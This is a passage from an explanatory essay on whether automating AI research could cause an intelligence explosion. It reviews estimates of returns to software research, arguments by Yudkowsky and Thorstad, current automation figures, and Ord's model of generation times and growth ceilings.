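Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider whether better software alone could produce this acceleration on a fixed stock of hardware. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The tipping point is when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

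Eth and Davidson's measure, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all research so far. It corresponds to λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1+λ−β.) The table gives estimates they take from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its last column shows what each estimate would imply if AI did all the research without duplicating work.

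| Software | r | Time per doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming (allocating limited resources) | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Checking whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to the estimate for image recognition, but its plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this doesn't rule out progress fizzling out. The estimate also measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, and it covers the efficiency of training a system rather than of running it.

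Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies leave out. AI companies also improve their models after training and give them new abilities, which would raise r to between 1 and 4. But past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, so researchers could run more and larger experiments, and they may also have found easy improvements each time a new scale of computing became available. With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2.

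Eth and Davidson's range doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down, though they think acceleration is at least fairly likely. If the first doubling takes a month, an r of 0.5 would make software 13 times as efficient after a year, while an r of 2 would make it infinitely efficient in less than three and a half months.

More efficient software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which might compensate for fixed hardware. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But small experiments are a poor guide to methods that work only at large scale.

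λ may also not stay constant. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models, each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI finds this implausible because people have to divide research into useful tasks and combine the results. Suppose that effort beyond a thousand times today's level did not help at all. Once AI labour reached that level, effort would effectively be constant, and each doubling of the level of technology would again take longer than the last. Epoch AI still thinks automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

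### Feedback through other industries

Software progress that wouldn't accelerate on its own might still do so with feedback from the wider economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two further kinds of feedback. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

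A simpler calculation shows how 5% could matter. Suppose that software doubles only 0.8 times for each doubling of AI labour, so that software progress alone would slow down. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI chips have improved by about 5 doublings for each doubling of research, though they warn that this may be too high. If chip research is 5% automated, doubling AI labour raises the effort on chips by 0.05 doublings, which improves chips by 0.25 doublings. AI labour depends on both chips and software, so the two contributions add up to 1.05 doublings, just above the one doubling needed for growth to accelerate.

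The calculation ignores the time it takes to build chip factories and assumes that human researchers don't hold up the automated work. Benjamin Jones (2025), the economist who studied the burden of knowledge, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. If AI does 90% of the work instantly but people take as long as before on the remaining 10%, research can be at most ten times as fast. If AI does 99%, the limit is a hundred times. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough, which would keep raising this limit.

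### Yudkowsky's case for large returns

Data on past software research can't show what would happen if researchers became more intelligent, because human researchers' intelligence stayed much the same. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for evidence in a longer history. He asks how much more intelligent a system becomes when it applies its intelligence to improving itself, which he calls the returns on "cognitive reinvestment".

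Yudkowsky's argument for large returns begins with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. Later inventions such as agriculture, science and computers brought compounding gains, but people couldn't use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so Yudkowsky concludes that it should grow much faster than we have.

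He also sets out the opposing view, that intelligence yields logarithmic returns because most search spaces are exponentially large. If w units of work improve a system by log₁₀ w units, a million units of work improve it by 6. Putting those 6 units back into the work raises the improvement only to 6.000003, so self-improvement effectively stops.

The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks. Natural selection improved brains from outside, so its record doesn't show how well a brain can design a better one. Yudkowsky himself calls this short version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". If Cannell is right that language and culture, rather than unusual brains, explain most of the human advantage, the same history is also weaker evidence about the returns on better brains.

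Yudkowsky's most useful comparison is with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, the reaction grows. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons that emerge at once had reached an average of 1.0006 without them, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons in either case, but each generation is much shorter without the late neutrons.

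Fermi knew about delayed neutrons and could calculate when to stop. Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make the equivalent calculation for AI.

### Thorstad's case against

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that believers in an intelligence explosion haven't justified the growth they predict. In one model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Growth has to stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, so showing that it is fast now isn't enough.

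His cautionary example is world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 1960 projection failed largely because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, not because growth reached a physical limit. A feedback loop in AI research could also end by choice, if developers or governments decided not to turn each improvement into more research.

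Thorstad makes a similar criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that as intelligence increases, the ability to design intelligent systems increases at least proportionally. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet he helped to create the computer. Thorstad answers that this is evidence about one level of intelligence, whereas an explosion requires the relationship to hold at all higher levels. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than Turing without inventing computers.

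He then argues that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cites the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of the research behind Moore's law.

Critics commenting on Harris's summary reply that standard growth models predict explosive growth despite strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can replace human researchers and society can keep adding more AI. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors per chip rose about 3 million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would have far outpaced the difficulty of the work. Falling research productivity therefore rules out an explosion only if it falls faster than AI labour grows.

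One commenter defending Thorstad says that he never treated diminishing returns as decisive. They are one of his five reasons for demanding stronger evidence, which also include bottlenecks, physical constraints and the small gains from better hardware. On hardware, Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But a gain that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another, as with Elo ratings in chess.

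Thorstad is right that present evidence doesn't show that an explosion will happen. But his evidence that research gets harder doesn't make one improbable, because Eth and Davidson's range for r extends well above 1.

### Automation so far

AI already does much of the routine work at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. By Anthropic's own count, its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These last two percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

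These figures don't measure how much faster AI is improving. Suppose a project consists of steps that must be done in order, and AI completes 26% of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then goes only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret, because AI may write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

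Rapid progress isn't proof of feedback either. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that their abilities have grown rapidly for five years. Two of its researchers have worked with seven economists on simple models of whether to expect that growth to accelerate. Companies also hired more people and bought more computers over those years, so better evidence of feedback would be progress that sped up by more than the extra staff and hardware could explain.

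Automation could also bring a one-time gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent helping to improve an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. They mention several researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, who think agents currently pick only low-hanging fruit. A robot that can reach two metres raises the harvest by quickly clearing the lower branches, but people still have to climb for the rest. Growth can keep accelerating only if some of the apples the robot picks help it reach higher.

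### Why acceleration need not reach infinity

If the feedback becomes strong enough, the simple model predicts infinite efficiency by a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects this to literally happen. He also shows that the prediction depends on treating improvement as continuous, as if AI benefited from each advance immediately. But developers have to finish a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time.

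Suppose dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and t in years. If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If improvement instead comes in annual steps, each adding A² to A, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on. A then grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date because only a finite number of steps have passed.

A can become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many generations pass before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers whose speed doubled whenever computers became twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and all the doublings together take four years. The generation time must also shrink quickly enough. If generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3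 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have passed.

Under Solomonoff's schedule, the size of each generation's improvement hardly matters, because A would become infinite within four years even if each generation added only 1 to it. Ord proves that A becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one.

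Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign that growth will become infinite. If a system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued in that pattern, its growth would keep accelerating, but its ability would be finite at any given time. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on how the loop behaves later.

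Some measures could become infinite without much consequence. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time. Ord points out that a system that never failed at these tasks would have an infinite time horizon but might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new examples.

### A floor on generation time

The most powerful models take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient training could shorten this. For example, developers could use a thirtyfold gain in efficiency to train a model that is effectively ten times as large in a third of the time. If each training run were shorter than the last, training time might approach zero.

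Ord thinks automated research is very unlikely to compound without limit. Each improvement loop probably has some minimum time. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software that organises its own work, but they improve a small part of the system and their gains would probably soon run out. Better training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

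Suppose every generation doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If generations can keep getting shorter without limit, A becomes infinite after ten years. If no generation can take less than one month, A doubles 24 times in a little over nine years and then once a month, reaching about 9 billion times its starting level after ten years.

Ord thinks that a real explosion might follow this pattern. Growth would begin at the exponential rate that human research can sustain, then accelerate as machines shortened the generation time, and settle into a much faster exponential once that time reached its floor. Finally it would level off at a ceiling. He lists six possible kinds:

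- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and it couldn't predict every chaotic system or win a game that was stacked against it.
- Resources are limited. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program running on the same hardware.
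- Training data may lack important information, especially about context and skills that people can't easily put into words.
- The first system may be unable to find the improvements it would need to reach any of these other limits.

The limits on chips, neural networks and data resemble the limit in Derex's spear-thrower example, which people could pass only by inventing a different weapon, the bow. An AI system good at improving neural networks might never think of an alternative to them. If it did, growth could resume towards a higher limit, but the limits that physics sets on energy and memory would remain.

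### What an explosion would do for the rest of knowledge

In these models, A is the efficiency of AI software, not the stock of human knowledge. Ord calls this a labour explosion because it increases research work without making the researchers more intelligent. Medicine, physics and engineering would gain from the extra labour, but each could still have its own diminishing returns.

Suppose that AI efficiency reaches a ceiling and leaves society with a million times as much research labour as today. The economy's productivity currently grows by 1% a year, β is 3.1, and λ is 1. One year of research would achieve as much as a million years at today's effort, but productivity would rise only 28-fold. In the second year it would rise another 25%. After ten years it would be 59 times its original level, and after a century 124 times.

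This would be an enormous change by today's standards. But if research labour stopped growing, each further doubling of productivity would again take 8.6 times as long as the last, as in the table's column for constant effort. An explosion in AI could therefore produce one large burst of progress in other fields, followed by a long slowdown, without any field running out of discoveries.

The real burst would probably be smaller, because many experiments take time no matter how many researchers there are. Higher intelligence could make the burst larger if it let AI systems find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would find. These models leave that possibility out, which Ord considers an important gap.
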